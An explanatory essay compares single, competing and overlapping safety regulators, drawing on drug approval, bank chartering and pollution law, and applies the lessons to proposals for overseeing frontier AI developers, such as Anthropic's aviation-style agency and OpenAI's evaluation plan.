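# Single or Competing Regulators: Which Produces Safer Rules, and What Other Industries Show for AI

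## What a single regulator, competing regulators and overlapping regulators are

A safety regulator is a body with legal power to limit the harm that firms' products and operations do to people. Examples include drug agencies, bank supervisors, aviation authorities and pollution inspectorates, and some private organisations do similar work under a government licence. Industries differ in how many regulators oversee each firm and whether the firm can choose among them. Under a single regulator, every firm in the field must get approval from the same body or follow its rules. A firm may choose among competing regulators, so each regulator can gain or lose firms. Overlapping regulators have power over the same firm at the same time, and the firm must satisfy all of them.

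Governments now face this choice for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. National authorities, American states and would-be private overseers all want a role in overseeing it. A company can build a model in one place and sell it almost everywhere, so the rules it must follow depend heavily on whether it can choose its overseer.

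### What a regulator does

The four main tasks of safety regulation are writing rules, approving particular products or plants, testing or inspecting them, and punishing violations. American pollution law includes all four. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws* (2026), the federal statutes generally prohibit certain releases of pollutants unless the polluter holds a permit. Pollution is diffuse and hard to trace to one source, so many of these laws also require firms to monitor themselves and report the results. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews the reports, sends inspectors to take samples and interview staff, and follows up on tips from employees and the public. Violators may face an agency order or fine, a civil lawsuit or, if they acted with the required degree of intent, criminal prosecution.

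Several bodies can share these tasks. State agencies often take the lead in issuing permits and inspecting plants under the same federal laws, and many of the statutes let private citizens sue violators. The split is even clearer for toxic air pollutants. The EPA writes national limits for each category of major source, and a state may then take over enforcing them, according to the agency's *Government Partnerships to Reduce Air Pollution*. An industry regulated this way has one main rule-writer and potentially dozens of inspectorates, so the number of regulators can differ by task.

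### One everyday example of each

New medicines in the United States have a single regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section forbids anyone to sell a new drug across state lines without a current approval. The applicant must submit full reports of its safety and effectiveness studies, the drug's complete composition, a description of how and where the company makes it, and the proposed label. If the FDA refuses approval, the company can ask for a hearing or run more studies, but it cannot take the same application to another agency.

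Banks can do something close to that. The federal government began chartering national banks in 1863, alongside the existing state-chartered banks, and most banks can still apply for either kind of charter (Mullin, 2019, *Shopping for Bank Regulators*). The charter is the bank's licence to operate, and it determines who supervises the bank. Fitzgerald, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports that 83 percent of community banking organisations (those with under $10 billion in assets) had state charters in March 2025, up from 73 percent 25 years earlier. In 2019 Fifth Third, a large bank with branches in many states, won approval to swap its state charter for a national one so that it could deal with one examiner instead of going state by state. Small banks have mostly moved in the opposite direction, and one reason Mullin reports is that a state regulator is more likely to answer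 the phone.

A factory has no such choice. The Clean Air Act lets states and localities set and enforce their own emission limits, as long as these are at least as strict as any federal limit. If the federal limit for a pollutant is 100 tonnes a year, a state may set a limit of 80, which the factory must then meet, but not one of 120. A state or local agency usually issues the factory's operating permit, and the EPA can still inspect the factory and take action against it. This kind of overlap is the basis of polycentric governance, in which many formally independent decision-makers take account of one another.

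Real systems mix these arrangements. A bank that chooses a state charter answers to both its state regulator and a federal agency, which take turns leading its examinations or conduct them jointly. The Clean Air Act overrides certain state rules on moving sources of pollution, such as vehicles. Lawyers call this preemption, and it moves a field with overlapping regulators towards having a single one.

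### When the most lenient regulator decides, and when the strictest does

Whether people can choose their regulator or must satisfy several matters more than the number of regulators. Parisi, Schulz and Klick illustrate this in *Two Dimensions of Regulatory Competition* with two imaginary offices that both license barbers. If a licence from either office is enough, a barber refused by one can try the other, so the more lenient office in effect sets the standard for the trade. If a barber needs both licences, one refusal is final, so the stricter office sets the standard. Parisi and colleagues call the first situation "alternative" competence and the second "concurrent" competence, a distinction that disappears when there is only one office.

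If regulator *i* demands safety level *sᵢ*, a firm that can choose its regulator faces the minimum of the *sᵢ*, and a firm that must satisfy every regulator faces the maximum. This assumes the demands are fixed, but regulators may change theirs in response to one another. To show how, Parisi and colleagues generalise an example from the economists James Buchanan and Yong Yoon, in which two people own a car park and a driver needs a permit from each. The owners charge *x₁* and *x₂*, and the share of drivers willing to pay is 1 − *x₁* − *x₂*. The first owner earns *x₁*(1 − *x₁* − *x₂*), which is highest when *x₁* = (1 − *x₂*)/2. The second owner reasons the same way, so each charges 1/3. A driver who parks pays 2/3 in total, and a third of drivers park. A sole owner would charge 1/2, and half of drivers would park. Two separate owners keep more drivers out than one would because each ignores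 the revenue the other loses when a higher price turns drivers away.

The conditions that a regulator attaches to its approval act like a price. When several regulators must all approve, they tend to demand more in total than a single regulator would. If one approval is enough, each regulator has an incentive to demand less, because the one that asks for more loses the applicant to its rival.

Whether that is good or bad depends on regulators' motives and how much they know. If regulators are benevolent and fully informed, Parisi and colleagues conclude, a single regulator (or several that coordinate) does best. If they mainly use their power to benefit themselves, letting applicants choose among them restrains them, while requiring applicants to satisfy all of them adds to the damage. Much of the disagreement between supporters of one regulator and supporters of several is about which description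 is accurate.

The pattern also reverses for activities that are lawful unless banned. The strictest regulator decides if any one of several can impose a ban, but the most lenient can block a ban that requires them all to agree. Asking how many bodies must agree before the activity can go ahead is therefore more reliable than counting the bodies with a say. Pratt (2018) draws a related distinction in *Race to the Bottom?*, arguing that the effect of having several international institutions in one field depends on how much they differ, and that states shop among those that can substitute for one another.

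The terms "most lenient" and "strictest" simplify in two ways. Firms do not always want leniency, as the banks that moved for convenience show, and a firm's customers may value a demanding regulator's approval more. Regulators' demands also often differ in kind as well as degree. If one regulator requires a particular filter and another requires monthly sampling, a firm under both has to do both, which is more than either regulator asked for.

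### Who competes, and over what

Governments compete when a firm can move to another jurisdiction or threaten to. In a race to the bottom, one country weakens its rules to attract business, others lose business and weaken theirs in response, and all end up worse off than if they had coordinated. In a race to the top, countries match a stricter rival's rules so that their firms can keep selling there. Radaelli describes both theories in *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, but doubts the first. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns for lighter regulation, argues in *Regulatory Competition* that competition among governments can give businesses cheaper and more efficient rules.

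Public agencies within one country can compete too, as the bank regulators do, and a firm can switch between them by filing an application, without moving its buildings. Private certifiers compete for clients, and a firm can hire a different one each year. In a regulatory market, government would set the required outcomes and license such companies as private regulators, and firms would buy oversight from them. A narrower version, which California's verification law takes up, uses independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess the safety of AI systems. Changing certifier is generally far cheaper than moving a factory abroad, so evidence about factories may be a poor guide to how certifiers compete.

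Bank regulators compete mainly over fees, access and the manner of supervision, because banks in principle face the same regulatory standards under either charter. Mullin reports that Tennessee advertises its accessibility and lower fees to banks. Such a regulator has little room to offer laxer rules, but it can examine banks more leniently. Outsiders have more trouble seeing competition over compliance checks than competition over rules, because rules are published and an inspector who asks fewer questions may leave no record of it.

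Even without competition, how strictly a regulator checks compliance can change a good deal while the rules stay the same. The EPA needed no new statute to shift its enforcement priorities under Presidents Biden and Trump. Under Biden, according to the Congressional Research Service, it planned to raise the share of its inspections in areas of environmental-justice concern (places where pollution weighs heavily on disadvantaged communities) from about 30 percent to 55 percent. Under Trump, it stopped considering environmental justice in enforcement decisions in March 2025, and in December 2025 it told staff to prioritize helping firms comply.

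### What makes a rule safer

A regulator that approves products can make a false approval, which lets through something dangerous, or a false rejection, which blocks something safe. A long delay has the same effect as a false rejection while it lasts. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, give an example of each from the FDA. Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found double the rate of heart attacks and strokes. In a controversial memorandum, an FDA epidemiologist attributed 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003 to the use of Vioxx in place of similar drugs. The second example is beta-blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients late. One critic, William Wardell, claimed that the delay of a single beta-blocker led to over 10,000 deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting find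 his claim plausible but note that he didn't base it on a rigorous statistical method, and they know of no study that has confirmed or refuted it.

A stricter rule reduces false approvals but increases false rejections, unless the regulator also gets better at telling good products from bad. A stricter rule is therefore not necessarily safer. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution* argues that, for medicines, greater safety is "not synonymous with more stringent regulation", a point one can accept without sharing the group's general hostility to regulation. Radaelli similarly objects to the words "top" and "bottom" because people disagree about which end is which, and he would rather ask about the quality of regulation than its strictness.

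Adding regulators shifts the balance between approving dangerous products and blocking safe ones. Suppose two reviewers each pass 10 percent of dangerous products and block 10 percent of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either reviewer's approval is enough, 19 percent of dangerous products get through (1 − 0.9²) and 1 percent of safe ones are blocked (0.1²). If both must approve, 1 percent of dangerous products get through and 19 percent of safe ones are blocked. Carpenter and Ting report the same pattern from earlier research on duplication in public agencies. These results depend heavily on the mistakes being independent. Regulators who rely on the same data, methods or assumptions make correlated errors, and if two reviewers always make the same mistakes, both error rates stay at 10 percent.

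Some of the damage may also be external harm, meaning harm to people outside the firm, its customers or the regulator's own territory. The standard example is smoke that drifts over a state line, and the Clean Air Act requires each state's plan to prohibit emissions that contribute significantly to air quality problems in a downwind state. Similarly, the federal regulator of national banks and most state bank regulators get their funding from fees on the banks they supervise, but the federal deposit insurer bears the loss when a bank fails. A regulator may therefore satisfy its firms and voters with a rule that is unsafe when harm to everyone else is included.

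Regulators can also fall to regulatory capture, which means they come to serve the firms they oversee instead of the public. In the economist George Stigler's 1971 account, which *Globalization and the Effect of Interest Group Pressure* summarises, an industry uses the state's power over licences to keep out newcomers or fix prices, and gives politicians votes and campaign money in return. A captured regulator can therefore be very strict towards the rivals of the firms it serves. The article *AI regulation* describes how capture can instead lead to leniency, when companies share their gains with a local jurisdiction that then offers them light rules.

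This makes regulators hard to compare by their records. Firms decide what to submit based partly on how they expect the regulator to respond. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does, pays for each experiment, and can withdraw the product before the regulator sees it. A demanding agency may therefore deter the worst products without rejecting any. Where firms can also choose among regulators, each regulator receives a different mix of applications, so a low count of bad approvals may reflect either careful review or an easier set of applicants.

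## The case for one regulator

The case for a single regulator rests more on incentives than on regulators' records. A regulator with power over the whole field has less reason to neglect harm to outsiders than one that answers to a single state or depends on fees from firms that could leave. Supporters add that a single body can concentrate scarce expertise and spare firms many versions of the same rule.

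### When harm crosses a border

Suppose two neighbouring states must each decide whether to adopt a strict safety rule. Adopting it costs a state 4 and prevents harm worth 3 in each state. If both adopt it, each pays 4 and avoids 6 of harm, for a net gain of 2. If neither does, each gains 0. If only one does, it pays 4 to avoid 3 of harm and so loses 1, while its neighbour gains 3 without paying anything.

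| One state's gain | Neighbour is strict | Neighbour is lax |
|---|---|---|
| It is strict | 2 | −1 |
| It is lax | 3 | 0 |

A state gains 1 by choosing the lax rule, whatever its neighbour does. Both therefore choose it and get 0, when each would have got 2 if both had been strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A regulator over both states would weigh the full 6 of averted harm against the cost of 4 and choose the strict rule.

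The result disappears if all 6 of the harm averted is at home. A strict state then gains 2 and a lax one 0, whatever its neighbour does, so each adopts the rule without a common regulator. In general, a state adopts a rule if the harm averted at home exceeds the cost, but the rule is worth having if the harm averted everywhere exceeds the cost. In this example, each state would adopt the rule if more than 4 of the 6 were at home. If the 6 were spread evenly over 50 states, each state's rule would avert only 0.12 at home, and none would adopt it.

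The worst harms people fear from frontier AI look more like the 50-state case. If someone used a model to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, the victims could be anywhere, while the developer's home state would bear much of the cost of slowing the company down. California, New York and Illinois have still passed frontier safety laws, so state governments evidently consider more than the costs and benefits within their own borders.

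A race to the bottom can also start when firms cross borders but harm does not. Suppose the full harm of 6 stays in the state that allows it, but a lax state can win a factory worth 3 in wages and taxes from a strict neighbour. The lax state gets 3, and the strict one gets 2 − 3 = −1. These payoffs are the same as in the table, so both states again choose lax rules, and the factory stays where it was.

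Scholars dispute whether states end up there. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, describes the reply of another legal scholar, Richard Revesz. Drawing on a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, Revesz argues that a state will relax its pollution rules only while its residents value the extra wages more than the cleaner air they give up. On this view, competition makes the rules laxer but leaves residents better off. Swire accepts the logic but not the assumptions that no pollution crosses state lines, that officials can measure every cost and benefit, and that they always do what citizens want. He also points out that the states in the model never react to one another's decisions, so a prisoner's dilemma could not arise.

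Swire puts more weight on lobbying than on the prisoner's dilemma. A polluter knows what a rule will cost it and has to pay early, in dollars. The people who would breathe cleaner air benefit later, in ways that are hard to price, and many never learn that the rule would help them. Most of the lobbying therefore comes from polluters. The pressure can reverse when the harm is visible and concentrated, as it is for the neighbours of a proposed waste dump. A town may then refuse a facility that the region needs.

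Industry can lobby a national agency too, which somewhat weakens the case for one regulator. Swire cautions that showing how competition among states fails does not settle whether federal standards would do better. Harm to people outside a state is a stronger argument for one regulator, because a regulator with power over everyone affected has a reason to count harm that the state would ignore.

### Expertise in one place

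Testing an advanced AI model for danger requires people and information that few governments have. Lehane (2026) argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that no state can fully replicate the federal government's expertise, resources and access. Lehane is head of global affairs at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The access he means includes classified systems, which matter because testers may need secret government information to check whether a model could help build a weapon.

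Better expertise can reduce both false approvals and false rejections, while adding another reviewer cannot. In the earlier example, two reviewers with 10 percent error rates passed 1 percent of dangerous products and blocked 19 percent of safe ones when both had to approve. If pooling their staff produced one reviewer with 5 percent error rates, that reviewer would block far fewer safe products but pass five times as many dangerous ones. Someone who mainly fears a catastrophe might still prefer the two weaker reviewers, provided their mistakes were independent.

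A single regulator may still lack the expertise it needs. In 2026 California legislators considered a bill for a seven-member commission to write standards for AI auditors. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill, the state's Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could judge technical standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. This is a good objection to a small commission with a huge remit, but it has less force against an agency that covers only a few catastrophic risks.

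### An aviation authority for AI

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an agency of that narrower kind in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He would base AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American agency that certifies aircraft. Any model above a set amount of computing power would have to undergo tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of those four areas.

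Amodei previously supported lighter laws that made companies disclose their safety practices. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. He now thinks there is enough evidence of what the dangers are, and cites the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to find serious flaws in software.

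One authority can still use many testers. Amodei would let either a government agency or private organisations do the testing, with the government authorising and inspecting the private ones. A more detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published the same month would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would engage at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's risk report. A government agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

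This brings back some choice, because a developer might look for the least demanding evaluator. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Random assignment matters more under one of Anthropic's optional safeguards, which would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. The agency could still act if a developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations, or if the evaluator was biased, unqualified or short of time or access. Otherwise, it would need a finding of serious risk from the developer or the evaluator, so a developer that picked its evaluator could influence what the agency was able to block.

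Other AI companies want a central body with less power. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the proposal, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), calls this a sharp difference from Anthropic's plan. Under OpenAI's proposal, if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This prevents queues, but models would be released untested if CAISI were understaffed.

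Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis prefers a body like the one that polices Wall Street brokers, which the industry funds and a federal agency oversees. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), companies would at first share their models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.

### Lessons from international bodies

A national regulator competes with regulators in other countries, just as a state regulator competes with those in other states. Tshilidzi Marwala warns in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* that developers may move to countries with lighter rules. But he thinks a single global regulator is unlikely, because governments consider AI too important to give up control of it. He recommends mutual recognition, where countries would accept one another's certificates for a shared set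 of core safety standards.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) draw lessons for a central AI body from the history of treaties and international organisations. One advantage they find is political power. The World Trade Organization is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules.

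Environmental policy has no comparable central body, and its treaties have sometimes worked against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to agree to correct this. Having many forums is also expensive because each needs its own experts, and poorer countries and civil-society groups struggle to attend them all.

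The same history is also a reason for caution, because international agreements can take years. Governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on climate change for three years and then waited another eight for it to take effect. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on a round of tariff cuts in eight months, but the round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months. Cihon and colleagues expect talks on AI to be especially slow, because a few countries have far more at stake than the rest and companies know more about AI than governments do.

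Cihon and colleagues also worry that a central body could not adapt when the problem changed. If it failed, the whole system would fail with it, whereas a scattered system fails completely only if all its parts fail together. A central body may also have to weaken its rules to attract members, as negotiators of the Paris climate agreement did so that the United States could join. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a central body could be better or worse than fragmentation, depending on how well it is designed.

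Only some of this applies to a national agency. Countries can refuse to join an international body, but a company selling in the United States cannot opt out of the FDA's system, so an agency does not have to weaken its rules to attract members. It can still be slow and rigid, however. Amodei writes that Congress can take years to act while AI changes completely. He also says, from experience with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, that under a fixed list of requirements, 95 percent of the compliance effort can easily go to things that turn out to matter little. Anthropic would have the agency review at least once a year which developers the rules cover, but this helps only if the agency is willing to change the rules.

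### Stricter rules, or fewer of them

Many people who want one national standard for AI worry more about paperwork than about catastrophe. In his December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump criticizes "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is hardest on start-ups. In *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro (2025) argues that the patchwork fragments the American market and weakens the country's competitive position. The number of state AI laws is growing. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*.

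Differing state rules burden start-ups more than large firms because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose a firm spends $200,000 to learn one state's rules and document its compliance. Doing this for 50 different sets of rules would cost $10 million, which is 1 percent of revenue for a firm that takes in $1 billion and all the revenue of a firm that takes in $10 million. Complicated rules can therefore protect the largest companies from competition.

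However, the costs add up this way only when the rules differ in kind. If they differ only in strictness, a firm can comply with all of them by meeting the strictest. Frontier safety laws differ less in kind than talk of 50 regimes implies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds four measures that recur across state bills and international rules for frontier developers. Some of these laws also exempt small firms. The Illinois law, for example, covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The patchwork argument is more convincing for the many other state AI laws, such as those on synthetic media.

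Some critics of state regulation argue that it will be both too weak and too burdensome. The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*, for example, predicts that states will cut rules to win investment and that companies will suffer under fifty frameworks. Both could happen, in different states or on different subjects, but the first problem would call for a national rule stricter than the states' rules, and the second for a lighter one.

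The two camps disagree about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. When a firm must meet both a federal minimum and a state rule, removing the state rule can lower the standard but cannot raise it. People who want strict rules therefore have reason to accept preemption only in return for a federal law at least as strong as the state laws it replaces. Anthropic takes roughly this position, with the strongest measures in its own framework as the minimum. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls one draft federal bill the best frontier safety framework yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

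Trump's order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and told the Attorney General to start challenging state laws before any such standard existed. OpenAI instead supports mandatory federal evaluations and independent audits, and wants federal law to preempt state laws on the same risks once the federal system is in place. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that most of what this system would need has yet to be built. If Congress preempted state laws before the system was ready, companies could spend years with no frontier safety regulator.

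### A single point of failure

David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, mocked Amodei's proposed agency as a "DMV for AI" (DMVs are the state offices that license American drivers). Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Sacks expects the agency to create long queues for approval and put the US at a disadvantage against China. Sacks also accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. He says frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". Amodei answers that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt smaller companies or less capable models.

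That answers the objection about small rivals but not the broader concern about capture. A single regulator gives lobbyists one target, and Cihon and colleagues agree that this can make capture cheaper. They add that a system with many bodies favors powerful companies and countries, which can afford to send representatives to all of them when smaller parties can't.

Competing regulators are a poor remedy for a single regulator captured by the firms it oversees. Suppose each regulator has a 10 percent chance of capture, independently of the others. With five competing regulators, the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, and firms can all move to that one. Overlapping regulators do provide a backup, because a firm that had to satisfy all five would face lax oversight only if all five were captured, a chance of 0.001 percent. Real regulators face some of the same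 lobbyists, so the true chance of all five being captured would be higher. Even so, the risk of a lax single regulator is a reason to add overlapping regulators rather than competing ones.

Supporters of a single regulator have a harder time answering the opposite failure, in which a regulator abuses its power to refuse permission. On June 12, 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic had no other American regulator it could ask for permission. The restriction on Fable 5 was temporary, but Kahn reports that it helped prompt the British government to study the effects of losing access to such models.

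Anthropic's framework offers several protections against such abuse. Congress could make the agency go to court before it restricts a model, require it to treat equally capable models alike, and give developers a fast route to judicial review. Going to court takes time, so Anthropic would allow emergency restrictions that lapse unless a judge upholds them. These protections are better suited to catching favouritism than honest error. If the agency's experts all rely on the same flawed test, a judge is unlikely to know more about it than they do, and there is no second regulator to run a different test.

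## The case that a regulator without rivals gives worse quality at a higher price

Some economists think the main problem with government regulation is that regulators have no competitors. *Regulating Regulators* (Baetjer, 2015) treats checking safety and quality as a service like any other and argues that a legal monopoly will provide it badly. Baetjer teaches economics at Towson University, and his article appeared in the journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A popular version, *Government Regulators are Monopolies* (2016), published by the free-market Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), opens with the claim that monopolies "provide poor quality at high cost".

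### A monopoly that firms cannot leave

The argument starts from the law, which gives firms no other regulator to choose. A drug company can pay a private laboratory for extra tests, but it cannot use the laboratory's approval in place of the FDA's. An agency can therefore write a bad rule without losing any of its firms, unlike a grocer, who loses customers to nearby shops by selling soft peppers.

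Only the voters remain, and Baetjer thinks they are too far removed to help. His longest example is American public schools. A parent unhappy with a teacher depends on the principal, who answers to a school board, which may answer to state officials, then legislators and finally the voters. Most voters have no school-age children, and one vote almost never decides an election, so few people bother to learn which candidates would run schools well.

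Taxes also fund the agency whether or not its rules help anyone, so it has no financial pressure to improve them. It has no profits or losses to show which rules are worth their cost, and no competitors whose methods it could copy. Bad rules therefore survive, and failure can bring an agency more power, as when Congress gave bank regulators new authority after the 2008 financial crisis.

Baetjer would replace these agencies with brands, private certifiers and insurers, and firms could switch between them or go without. He expects the market to punish laxity as well as excessive strictness. American banks once belonged to clearing houses, associations that settled payments between members, set capital standards and examined members' books. In his account, a clearing house that was too strict would lose members to a more lenient one, while one that was too lax would lose them as stronger banks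 bought its weak members. But a lax clearing house might gain members throughout a long boom and lose them only in the crash.

His main example of a bad rule also comes from banking. International capital rules let banks hold less capital against mortgage securities with top credit ratings, and American banks invested three times as heavily in these securities as other investors did. One mistaken rule pushed many banks into the same mistake, which is a real danger of having a single rule-writer. But the ratings were wrong too, and they came from private agencies that competed for the business of the firms selling the securities.

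### Budget-seeking agencies and people who can move

In his 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, William Niskanen assumed that the head of a monopoly government bureau seeks the largest possible budget. In his model, the legislature knows how much it values the bureau's work, but only the bureau knows what the work costs. The bureau offers a fixed amount of work for a fixed budget.

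Suppose *Q* thousand inspections a year are worth 10*Q* − *Q*² million dollars to the legislature and cost 6*Q* million. The net benefit is 4*Q* − *Q*², which is highest at 2,000 inspections, worth $16 million and costing $12 million. A budget-seeking bureau instead offers 4,000 inspections for $24 million. They are worth $24 million, so the legislature is no worse off than if it refused, but the $4 million net benefit is lost. The waste comes from doing twice as many inspections as are worthwhile, even though each one costs no more than it should.

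Niskanen thought rival bureaus would help because the legislature could learn from their offers what the work cost. His model better fits an agency that inspects too much than one that acts too slowly, and slowness was the usual complaint about the FDA.

Charles Tiebout's 1956 article *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* is the classic case for choice among governments. People pick the town whose services and taxes suit them, much as shoppers pick products in a market. The argument depends on demanding assumptions. It assumes that people can move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and need not live near a job. It also assumes that each town has a best size, that towns below that size try to attract residents, and that no town's services help or harm people in another.

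Safety regulation often violates the last assumption, since smoke and unsafe products cross borders. And when a firm picks its regulator, the danger may fall on other people, whereas Tiebout's movers live with the services they pick.

### What the price is, and what the quality is

The application fee is the most visible cost of regulation. According to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review written for emergency physicians, the fee to apply for approval of a new drug rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $2,374,200 in 2016. Firms also pay for the trials and paperwork that the rules require. Patients wait longer for new drugs, and they never get the ones that companies don't develop because approval would cost too much.

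Regulatory review is only part of the delay in getting a new drug approved. Grabowski and Wang's *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* cites an estimate from the late 1980s that a typical new drug took more than 12 years to get from first synthesis to approval, of which the FDA's review took 2.6 years. A regulator that reviewed drugs instantly would have saved only about a fifth of the total time, unless it also required less testing.

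Quality here means fewer false approvals and fewer false rejections for the same cost and delay. Baetjer also wants people with different tolerances for risk to be able to choose different standards. That is reasonable for a medicine, because the patient who accepts the risk also gets the benefit, but it makes little sense for a chemical plant, whose neighbours cannot each choose a different level of safety.

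### The 1962 drug law

Drug approval is the most studied test of the monopoly argument. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the first major cost-benefit study of the change. According to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, he compared what consumers gained from fewer ineffective drugs being sold with what they lost when effective drugs never reached the market.

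Peltzman found a large net loss. Wholly new drugs fell from an average of 42 a year in 1951–62 to 16 a year in 1963–70. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a magazine profile, reports his conclusion that the law and the FDA's enforcement of it halved the flow of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one. The share of drugs that didn't work was no lower than before. He put the net cost of preventable sickness and death at $300 million to $400 million a year, and added $50 million for the higher prices that came with less competition.

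Other economists disputed the study, starting with a comment by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. One problem is working out how much of the fall the law caused. Thalidomide had already made companies and doctors more cautious, and chemists may have used up the easier discoveries. New drugs also became scarcer in Britain, which did not have the American law. Another problem is that Peltzman inferred a drug's value partly from how much of it doctors prescribed. Doctors cannot easily tell from their own patients whether a drug works, because many people recover without treatment. If they often guess wrong, sales are a poor measure of what the law prevented.

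Even if all of Peltzman's numbers are right, they measure the cost of a stricter standard rather than the cost of monopoly. The FDA was the only agency that could approve a drug both before and after 1962. A rival regulator bound by the same law would have had to require the same proof.

Monopoly may still explain why an agency is slow to correct a standard that is too strict, but so may concern for its reputation. Grabowski and Wang note that a regulator's reputation suffers if it approves a drug that later proves dangerous, while the harm from delaying a good drug is hard to see. Officials at a second agency would have the same reason for caution, unless they lost work by being slow.

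### Faster reviews without a rival

In 1992 Congress changed the FDA's incentives without ending its monopoly. Drug companies began paying fees, and the FDA committed to reviewing the most novel drugs within six months and others within twelve. The law would expire after five years, so the agency risked losing the fees if it missed its targets.

Average review times had been about 30 months, but Olson (2002) reports that they fell below 20 months within two years and below 12 within six. More money alone does not explain this, because before 1992 reviews tended to take longer in years when the FDA had more staff, and several budget increases had done little to speed them up. After allowing for budgets, staff and workload, Olson attributes a 34 to 35 percent cut in review times to the reform itself. Her explanation assumes, as Niskanen's does, that administrators like bigger budgets, and Congress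 had made a bigger budget depend on faster reviews.

The reform also reduced a kind of favouritism. Before 1992, large firms and firms with more FDA experience got faster reviews, but those advantages disappeared among drugs approved in the next three years. The FDA approved 259 new compounds in the eight years from 1993, up from 170 in the previous eight.

Faster review may have made drugs less safe. Olson later studied 310 drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary from AHRQ, the federal health research agency that helped fund the work, links a review 10 months shorter to 12 percent more reports of serious adverse reactions in a drug's first two years on sale, and 11 percent more reported deaths. Grabowski and Wang found no such link once they allowed for other factors, including how novel a drug was and how long other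 countries had been using it. But they did find more serious reactions when a drug had spent less time on sale abroad. Faster approval meant that less safety information from foreign patients was available to protect American ones.

Deadlines might themselves cause harm if reviewers rush to meet them. Daniel Carpenter of Harvard compared 88 drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with 226 others. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given the FDA's strongest warning. These figures were corrected after the FDA found mistakes in the original study. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, reanalysed a follow-up by Carpenter and colleagues with cleaned data and found no robust or statistically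 significant link between approval near a deadline and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the reanalysis was not independent of the agency.

The reform's benefits probably outweighed its harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the economic gains from faster access to drugs were equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their worst-case estimate of the harm was about 56,000 years of life lost, assuming that the reform was responsible for all the later safety withdrawals and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. This estimate omits harm from drugs that stayed on the market, but that harm would have to be large to reverse the result.

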